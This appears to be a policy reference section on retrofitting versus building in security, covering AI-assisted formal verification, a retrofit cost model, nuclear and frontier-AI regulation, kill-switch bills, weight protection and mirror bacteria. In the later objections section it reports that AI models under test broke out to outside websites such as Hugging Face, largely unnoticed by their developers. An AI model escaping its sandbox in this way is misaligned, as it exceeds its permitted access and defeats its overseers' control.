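Formal verification, which uses computer-checked proofs, has been the most demanding way to add security later. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof for seL4, a small operating system core that researchers have used to confine AI agents, took 20 person-years. It needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. At that rate, one person verifies about 435 lines of code a year, and the Linux kernel, with over 20 million lines, would take about 46,000 person-years.

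In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would change this because it is unusually safe to let a language model write proofs. The model may produce nonsense, but a small, trusted program called a proof checker rejects any invalid step, and the model tries again. No one has to read the proof, though someone still has to check that it proves the right property.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests can't try every input, since an input of just 100 bytes has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values. The project turned the tests into formal statements, and Claude then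 proved that no input up to a set size could cause a crash.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library, that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory. The work was entirely a retrofit, since the original programmers had not written their code with proofs in mind. The proofs apply to the compiled programs.

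The guarantee is narrower than the one for seL4, whose proof shows that the code does what its specification requires. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the results cover 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor running Linux. A program that meets this guarantee can still send a password to the wrong person. But crashes and memory errors are a large class of flaw, and ruling them out in so many existing libraries would have seemed unrealistic a few years earlier.

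Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that security may stop being a race to patch the next flaw. Galois is a formal-methods company, so it stands to gain if customers agree. For now the race continues, because AI helps attackers as well. Anthropic warns that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software, and that the standard defenses are no longer enough.

After a flaw is found, someone still has to review the fix, release it and install it on every copy, and an attacker can use the flaw until then.

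AI therefore makes some late security work much easier, especially finding flaws, writing patches and proving that a patched program won't crash. It does little for devices that can't receive patches, and it makes waiting more dangerous for their owners, because attackers can use similar models to search old code for flaws.

### A simple cost model

The following model is this reference's own and does not come from the literature. It compares paying for protection during design with waiting to see whether anyone needs it. Building it in is the better choice if

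c < p(kc + qL),

where

- c is the cost of building the protection in
- p is the chance that it will turn out to be needed
- k is the retrofit multiple, or how many times as much it costs to add later
- q is the chance, if it is needed, that disaster strikes before the retrofit is finished
- L is the loss from that disaster.

Suppose the protection costs $1 billion, there is a 20 percent chance that it will be needed, a retrofit would cost three times as much, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. With a 1 percent chance of disaster before the retrofit, the expected cost of waiting is

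0.2 × (3 × $1 billion + 0.01 × $1,000 billion) = $2.6 billion,

so it is better to build the protection in. If there is no chance of disaster in the meantime, waiting has an expected cost of only $0.6 billion and is the better choice. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Retrofit multiple (k) | Chance of disaster first (q) | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0.2 billion | Wait |
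| 3 | 0 | $0.6 billion | Wait |
| 30 | 0 | $6 billion | Build in |
| 3 | 0.1% | $0.8 billion | Wait |
| 1 | 1% | $2.2 billion | Build in |
| 3 | 1% | $2.6 billion | Build in |

The multiple that Boehm and Menzies disagree about matters a great deal for an ordinary product, but hardly at all when the possible loss is very large. In the example, even a retrofit that costs no more than early protection is the worse choice if there is a 1 percent chance of disaster before the retrofit is done. The case for early security in survival-critical technologies therefore does not depend on the 30-fold and 100-fold figures.

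The decision requires an estimate of q, the chance of a disaster before the retrofit is finished, which depends on how long the retrofit takes. If the yearly chance of disaster is 0.2 percent, q is about 1 percent for a five-year retrofit and less than 0.01 percent for an update that reaches every copy in two weeks. In the example, that difference alone reverses the decision. Mosca's inequality for cryptography similarly tests whether a migration will finish in time to stop an attacker.

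The model leaves out a third option, which is paying a little now to make a later change fast. If a secure update mechanism costs $0.1 billion, lowers the retrofit multiple from 3 to 1 and delivers the protection in two weeks, the expected total is about $0.3 billion, well below the cost of either building everything in or waiting unprepared. But this works only for protections that an update can deliver, which excludes physical ones such as thicker walls.

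The model also leaves out the chance that early protection won't work. Designers may guard against the wrong threat or build in a measure that later fails, as would have happened if they had put the post-quantum scheme SIKE permanently into hardware. Waiting can reveal which protection is needed, but a retrofit may fail or be impossible at any price. The formula omits the ongoing burdens of security, such as slower research, and the fact that spending a given sum later is usually less costly than spending it now.

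Two omissions matter more for catastrophic risks. The company that pays c usually bears only a small part of L, so a choice can make sense for the company even if it is bad for everyone else. Nobody knows p or q for an event that has never happened, or what sum to put on human extinction. If L is large enough, the formula would justify almost any precaution, however unlikely the threat. It is more useful for showing which assumption a decision depends on than for calculating a budget.

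### What made the earlier retrofits slow

Four kinds of obstacle account for most of the delay in the retrofits described earlier, and some technologies face more than one. The cost of the work itself is seldom the reason.

| Obstacle | Where it slows change | What can shorten the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Warheads, chip circuits, data center walls and cables | Adding a separate part; faster replacement |
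| Shared protocols | Public-key cryptography, internet routing | Letting old and new systems work together; action by a few large operators |
| Owners who delay or refuse | US nuclear weapons, hospital devices, benchtop DNA synthesizers | Orders, money or a ban on further use |
| No central updates | Open-weight AI models, older synthesizers, devices with fixed keys | Often only replacement; for published weights, usually nothing |

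Securing hardware after it is built takes time, and more money can shorten that time only so far. Adding a separate part is quicker where that is enough, as with the coded locks for NATO's nuclear weapons.

Early adopters of a shared protocol gain little until others join, which delays adoption. A few organizations can end the delay suddenly if they control a large share of the system, as browser makers did with post-quantum key exchange and China's registry did with routing records.

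Reluctant owners can slow even a technically easy change. To save money, the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories put off refitting warheads. A hospital with a working infusion pump has a similar reason to wait, since it would have to pay for a new pump now to prevent an attack that may never happen.

Among otherwise similar systems, the difficulty of adding security later depends most on whether they can be updated centrally. A patch for DNA screening software can reach every company that uses it, but it can't reach an offline synthesizer. Similarly, a developer can update an AI model that stays on its own servers, but not copies of the weights that others have downloaded.

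## Ways governments could require secure design

A company may know how to make a product secure and still have good commercial reasons not to. One is that buyers can't see how secure a product is. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed that when sellers of used cars know which cars are bad and buyers don't, buyers offer only an average price and owners of good cars stop selling. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied the argument to software in 2001. Customers won't pay more for a secure program if they can't tell it from an insecure one, so the company that spent more on security earns less.

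Ross Anderson also explained why software companies benefit from entering a market early. A program often becomes more useful as more people use it, and customers who have built their work around it find it expensive to switch. The first company to win such a market may keep it for years, so a company can rationally sell an insecure version now and improve it later.

Most of the loss from a catastrophe would also fall on other people. The cost model in the previous section can show how much this matters. A company that bears only a share *s* of the loss will build protection in if

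c < p(kc + qsL).

In the earlier example, protection cost $1 billion and waiting had an expected cost of $2.6 billion. If the company bears 1 percent of the loss, its own expected cost of waiting is only

0.2 × (3 × $1 billion + 0.01 × 0.01 × $1,000 billion) = $0.62 billion.

The company therefore waits, although society as a whole would be better off if it added protection early. With these illustrative numbers, early protection would save the company money only if it had to bear more than 20 percent of the loss.

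### Collingridge's dilemma

A government that wants to correct this has to decide when to step in. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why acting early and acting late are both difficult. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote. By the time the harm is obvious, other industries and people's habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of cars. In the first decade of the 20th century, a British royal commission thought cars' most serious problem was the dust they raised from unpaved roads.

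The first half of the dilemma is less of a problem for security than for social effects such as traffic. Designers can safely assume that somebody will want to steal a weapon or misuse a DNA synthesizer, but it is harder to predict which protections will work. The makers of DNA screening software, for example, did not plan for AI-designed proteins.

Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse, look hard for signs of error, and avoid letting too much depend on one design too soon, rather than wait or try to predict better. A secure update mechanism follows this advice. But the advice assumes that people survive the error, which is a reason to act early on a technology whose first failure they might not survive.

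### Six instruments

Governments have several ways to impose a requirement, and they differ most in how early they act.

| Instrument | When it acts | Whom it reaches | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Before construction or sale | Everyone who wants to build or sell in the country | The regulator lacks expertise, or exempts old designs |
| Purchasing rules | Before the government buys or funds something | Suppliers that want public money | Private buyers are free to ignore them |
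| Liability and insurance | After harm, though premiums can act earlier | Companies with enough assets to sue for | The loss is larger than the company |
| Technical standards | During design | Companies that adopt them or that a law binds | They come late or ask for too little |
| Export conditions | Before goods or services go abroad | Exporters and foreign customers | Domestic use is exempt, and foreign substitutes appear |
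| Treaties | After ratification, often years later | Member states | States cheat or stay out |

Of these options, only licensing can stop every law-abiding domestic builder in advance. Section 524B does this for medical devices, while the Cyber Resilience Act mostly lets manufacturers assess their own products. Purchasing rules are quicker to introduce because a government needs no new law to decide what it buys, but they don't cover privately funded work, as the US policy on DNA synthesis shows.

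Liability makes a company pay for harm it has caused, which raises *s* in the formula above. But a company can't pay more than it has. A company worth $50 billion could cover at most 5 percent of a $1 trillion loss, well below the 20 percent that would change its decision. Courts would also be of little use after a catastrophe that few people survived.

Insurance can influence security earlier if the insurer inspects a design before setting the premium. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear plants to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together cover roughly $16 billion for one accident, and their insurers inspect them. But the act also limits what the owners owe beyond that amount. Insurers also avoid losses that could bankrupt them. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London market has required its cyber policies to exclude the most damaging attacks by states,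 which SL5 data centers are meant to stop.

Some US senators want to reduce the liability of large technology companies for security failures, a proposal that EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* criticizes. Liability alone won't prevent an extinction-level disaster, but it punishes companies for the smaller failures that often come first. Reducing it now would weaken one of the few existing incentives for secure design.

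Export conditions can force a design change if the seller has time to make one, which the Chip Security Act would provide. If a condition is imposed suddenly, the seller may have no way to comply with the product as built. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026), the department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. In a letter described by the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo (2026), members of both parties asked what legal authority and technical tests the decision was based on, and whether other models could face the same treatment.

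Treaties can bind governments that a domestic regulator has no authority over, but they are slow. In 2005 countries agreed to amend the convention on protecting nuclear material to cover the security of nuclear facilities as well, and the amendment took effect 11 years later. Treaties also depend on inspection. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system of inspections, and kept a large secret weapons program.

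### Aircraft and new reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve any commercial nuclear plant in the United States before it is built, so it can require changes to a design before construction starts. After September 11, 2001, the commission had to decide what to do about airliners used as weapons, which the designers of existing plants had not planned for.

Its rule of June 2009 applies to new designs. The designer must assess what would happen if a large commercial aircraft hit the plant, and must include features that keep two conditions true with less reliance on the operators:

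- the reactor core stays cooled, or the containment around it stays intact
- the spent fuel stays cooled, or its pool stays intact

The rule sets the required result and lets the designer choose the method, such as strengthening a wall or putting two backup pumps on opposite sides of the building so that one crash can't destroy both. The NRC's 2007 draft asked only for whatever was practicable, and the final rule replaced that with the two tests. They are still less strict than the tests for earthquakes, because designers may use realistic estimates instead of deliberately pessimistic ones.

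The rule changed at least one important design. In October 2009 the NRC told Westinghouse it had not shown that parts of the AP1000 reactor's new shield building, the outer structure an aircraft would hit, were strong enough. Westinghouse revised the building's design, and the NRC approved the amended design in December 2011, before the main construction of two AP1000s at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

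The 104 reactors already running did not have to meet the rule. In 2002 the NRC had ordered their owners to prepare for losing a large part of a plant to fire or explosion, and it made the order a permanent regulation in 2009. Owners bought portable pumps and other equipment, and they trained crews to keep the fuel cooled with whatever still worked. The commission considered this adequate. Under its rule on changes to existing plants, it can usually require more only if the change would improve protection substantially and enough to justify the cost. A thicker wall around a working reactor would probably have failed that test.

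This division was sensible, but protection built into the structure spreads only as fast as new plants are built. Seventeen years later, more than 90 reactors operate in the country, and only the two Vogtle units were designed under the rule. The retrofit was weaker because it relies on people acting correctly in a burning plant, but it reached every site within a few years. Exempting existing plants can also keep them running longer, because a strict rule for new ones makes replacement more expensive.

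The NRC said in a 2008 policy statement that designers of advanced reactors, many of which are smaller or use a coolant other than water, should consider safety and security together. The policy called for design features to do work that people would otherwise have to do. Developers can use the older licensing routes, where the aircraft rule applies, or Part 53, an optional route that the NRC completed in 2026. The version proposed in October 2024 kept an aircraft assessment and would have required designers to consider safety and security together.

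A separate proposal from 2024 would reward secure design by letting a plant replace some of its armed guards with other measures if its designers showed that even a successful attack would release little radiation. Guards cost money for as long as a plant operates, so this would give the developer a commercial reason to spend more on the design. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole, so the details may change again before many advanced reactors are running.

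The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could write a short rule that sets required results because engineers can calculate how an aircraft impact would damage concrete. An agency that licensed AI models could not calculate a model's behavior in a comparable way.

### Frontier AI law in December 2026

Laws and proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, differ in whether they apply before a company builds a model, before it releases one, or after release.

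| Measure | Status | Before building | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nothing specific | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Report serious incidents |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Nothing specific on weights | Protect model weights | Protection continues |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet a binding law | Notify the Commission when a model will pass the size threshold | Set a security goal, assess risks and report on the model | Monitor the model and report serious incidents |
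| White House Accord | Voluntary | Depends on standards due January 31, 2027 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Audits could continue |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Government testing | Liability and emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3, 2026 | No license to start training | Government approval | Power to block dangerous models |
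| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | No binding federal safety standards | Outside verification | Power to block dangerous models |

California's law, signed in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or alteration. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the law, including by failing to follow its own published framework. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer that plans only modest protections can comply by describing them accurately.

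Illinois goes further. Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that covered developers will have to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorized access. This duty matters even before release, because a thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist. Whether safeguards are sufficient will depend greatly on the attacker a court or regulator has in mind. Regulators could take a standard from NIST's draft SP 800-239 or RAND's security levels.

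The EU code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. For the largest models, the Act requires adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. Under the code, a developer names the attackers it intends to stop, including outsiders and its own staff, and chooses protections to match. The developer therefore has to write a threat model, but it has considerable freedom to decide how ambitious to be.

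Federal policy in the United States is less settled. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary review of models before release. The Center for American Progress quotes the order's promise not to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but argues that the export controls and other steps since April 2026 amount to licensing anyway. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) raised a similar concern with the administration, saying that a rigorous and predictable process needs a statute. Developers have a practical reason to want a statute, because they can't design for a requirement they learn about three days after launch.

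On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. In 2023, Ee and colleagues examined an earlier set of voluntary commitments and found that it did not include a pre-release review tied to the results of risk assessments. The January standards could add one, but because the accord is voluntary, a company could ignore them without breaking the law.

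#### The three proposals in Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and that under each the government could block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval for each release, while FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three.

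They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before companies used them internally or released them. Testing before internal use matters because a model can leak or help design its successor before any customer sees it. The regulator could also require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what goes into developing a model. This is the only provision in the three proposals that clearly restricts what a company builds in the first place.

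Its main weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although emergency powers would start almost at once. If Congress passed it in July 2027, the delayed measures would begin in January 2029, and companies would have chosen the sites, walls and chips for many data centers in the meantime. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, says the sponsors are still collecting comments. MONITOR and FRONTIER will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first.

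The July version of FRONTIER shows how a regulator might judge a model without a numerical limit like Walske's. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026) defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A licensed outside verifier would continuously assess the largest developers and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days. Weighing benefits against risks is a weak test for a technology that human survival depends on, because large benefits to customers could justify a large risk to everyone else.

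The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 is a narrower bill with a more typical design requirement. It would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. An inspector can test this ability, but it works only on copies that the developer controls, so the bill would need strong protection of model weights to achieve much.

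#### One law or many

The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework should replace state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. In June, OpenAI proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then overriding the states (summarized in Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute instead asked senators for a federal minimum that states can exceed (letter published by ARI, 2026).

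Conflicting rules are a bigger problem for design than for reporting. A company can send different reports to two states, but it can't easily build one data center to two incompatible plans. Rules that differ only in strictness cause less trouble, because the company can follow the strictest one.

### Mirror bacteria

Every instrument described so far works only if some achievable design is safe enough. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that no such design exists for mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made.

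Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, but living things use only one of them. Natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of all these molecules. Immune systems recognize bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror one. The viruses and microbes that control natural bacteria might not attack it either. Katarzyna Adamala and her colleagues warned that such an organism could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world.

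"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" considers making mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, as a safeguard. Evolution or a laboratory mistake might remove that dependence, and anyone who knew how to build the safe version could build an unsafe one. The paper therefore recommends that scientists not create mirror bacteria, even with engineered containment, unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not real, and that funders not support the work. Some of the scientists who wrote it had been working toward mirror cells.

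Other researchers think the organism would starve, because it could not digest much of the food that natural bacteria eat. According to the warning's technical report, however, some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no left- or right-handed form and would feed both natural and mirror bacteria. Scientists also disagree about where research should stop. The warning supports research on individual mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs. But a mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery would be useful for drugs and would also be a large step toward a living mirror cell.

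This advice was easier to give than similar advice about AI or nuclear weapons would be, because no company sells mirror bacteria, their likely benefits are available in other ways, and the researchers thought the first one was at least a decade away. Mirror bacteria are also close to the best case for acting early in Collingridge's sense, since researchers saw the harm while stopping was still easy. A government could enforce the advice through research grants now, and later through a licensing rule under which it rejects every application.

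### Objections to early requirements

Early rules may lock in the wrong design. A law that had required the failed post-quantum scheme SIKE would have been worse than no law. Regulators can reduce this risk by specifying the result, as the NRC did, and by reviewing the rule on a fixed schedule. Choosing what to regulate is harder. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that individual AI models are a poor target because powerful systems now combine several models with other software. It also argues that rules on how people use AI can burden developers just as heavily. Physical security avoids some of this problem because a vault for model weights remains useful whichever models a company stores in it.

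Rules that are expensive to follow may also protect large companies from small competitors. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, and an established company can benefit from a license that newcomers struggle to get. To avoid this problem, the July version of FRONTIER applied its heaviest duties only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that had also spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Such thresholds suit AI as long as dangerous models remain expensive to train, but they would suit DNA synthesis badly because a small supplier can ship the same dangerous sequence as a large one.

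Large companies can also influence the rules. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make dangerous releases harder to stop. Regulators need companies' technical knowledge, which is a good reason to also give regulators their own experts.

Companies also warn that strict rules at home will help rivals abroad. This is a serious concern for rules that slow research, as the SL5 measures would. But unlike most regulation, a requirement to protect model weights also keeps rivals from stealing them. For dangers that don't depend on theft, such as a foreign laboratory building mirror bacteria, only an agreement between governments or scientists would help much.

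A company that publishes its defenses in detail helps attackers, but if it publishes nothing, the public has to trust the company and the regulator. The NRC publishes the test that a reactor must pass but keeps the characteristics of the aircraft assumed to hit it confidential, and its inspectors can examine the full assessment. The July version of FRONTIER similarly called for published audits with sensitive parts removed. Withholding these details is compatible with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design as long as the protection would still work if they leaked.

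The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants new law to address demonstrated risks and close gaps in existing law, rather than be built around speculative disasters. In 2026, AI models under test broke into outside websites, including Hugging Face, where researchers share AI models. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) treats this as a demonstrated risk and argues that better monitoring and stronger sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can't reach other systems, could have prevented or limited the break-ins. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) adds that developers noticed most of them only long afterward.

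The EFF is right that a company that neglects basic precautions should not promise advanced ones. Established practice is also easier to write into law, because inspectors know what to look for. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that some members of Congress think current law may already be enough. But established practice was developed to stop criminals and ordinary spies, and it seldom includes shielded walls or hardware limits on outgoing data. It is also based on past incidents, so it helps least with failures that have never happened. Lawmakers could require established practice now and add the unusual protections where these take too long to put in place to wait for an incident.

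### Staged requirements and paid-for options

Staged requirements become stricter as a technology becomes more dangerous. The EU code allows developers to phase in security measures as their models' capabilities grow, so a company with a weak model doesn't have to pay for defenses against the most capable states. Staging also helps with the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, because regulators can learn from each stage before they write the next.

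Each stage of the requirements has to begin early enough for the work to be finished before the protection is needed. Suppose the strictest rules apply once a model can do something dangerous, and the building work takes 30 months. The model would be exposed for those 30 months unless the company stopped using it. The rules should therefore either take effect at a weaker capability that developers expect to reach at least 30 months earlier, or require the slow work first and leave the quick work, such as stricter access rules, for later. The SL5 draft takes the second approach.

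A government can also pay for the option to add security later. A data center's owner might leave space for shielding, route the cables through a few openings and strengthen the floor. Suppose this preparation costs $50 million and finishing the shielding later costs $600 million, compared with $500 million to install it during construction and $2 billion to add it to an unprepared building. If there is a 20 percent chance that anyone will need it, the expected costs are:

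| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Shield the building now | $500 million |
| Prepare now, finish if needed | $50 million + 0.2 × $600 million = $170 million |
| Do nothing now, retrofit if needed | 0.2 × $2,000 million = $400 million |

These illustrative figures leave out the risk of theft while the work is under way. Including it could easily reverse the ranking. The company would receive little of the benefit, so the public could reasonably pay the $50 million in return for the right to order the rest. In 1962, Wiesner wanted a similar option for coded locks.

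Since 2009, Britain has required developers of large new fossil fuel power plants to set aside space for carbon capture equipment and to show that adding it later would be feasible. The rule was cheap to meet because developers did not have to install the equipment, but for the same reason it cut no emissions by itself. A similar rule that left room to add security measures later would need to name an official with the money and authority to add them, and set a date by which that official must decide whether to do so.
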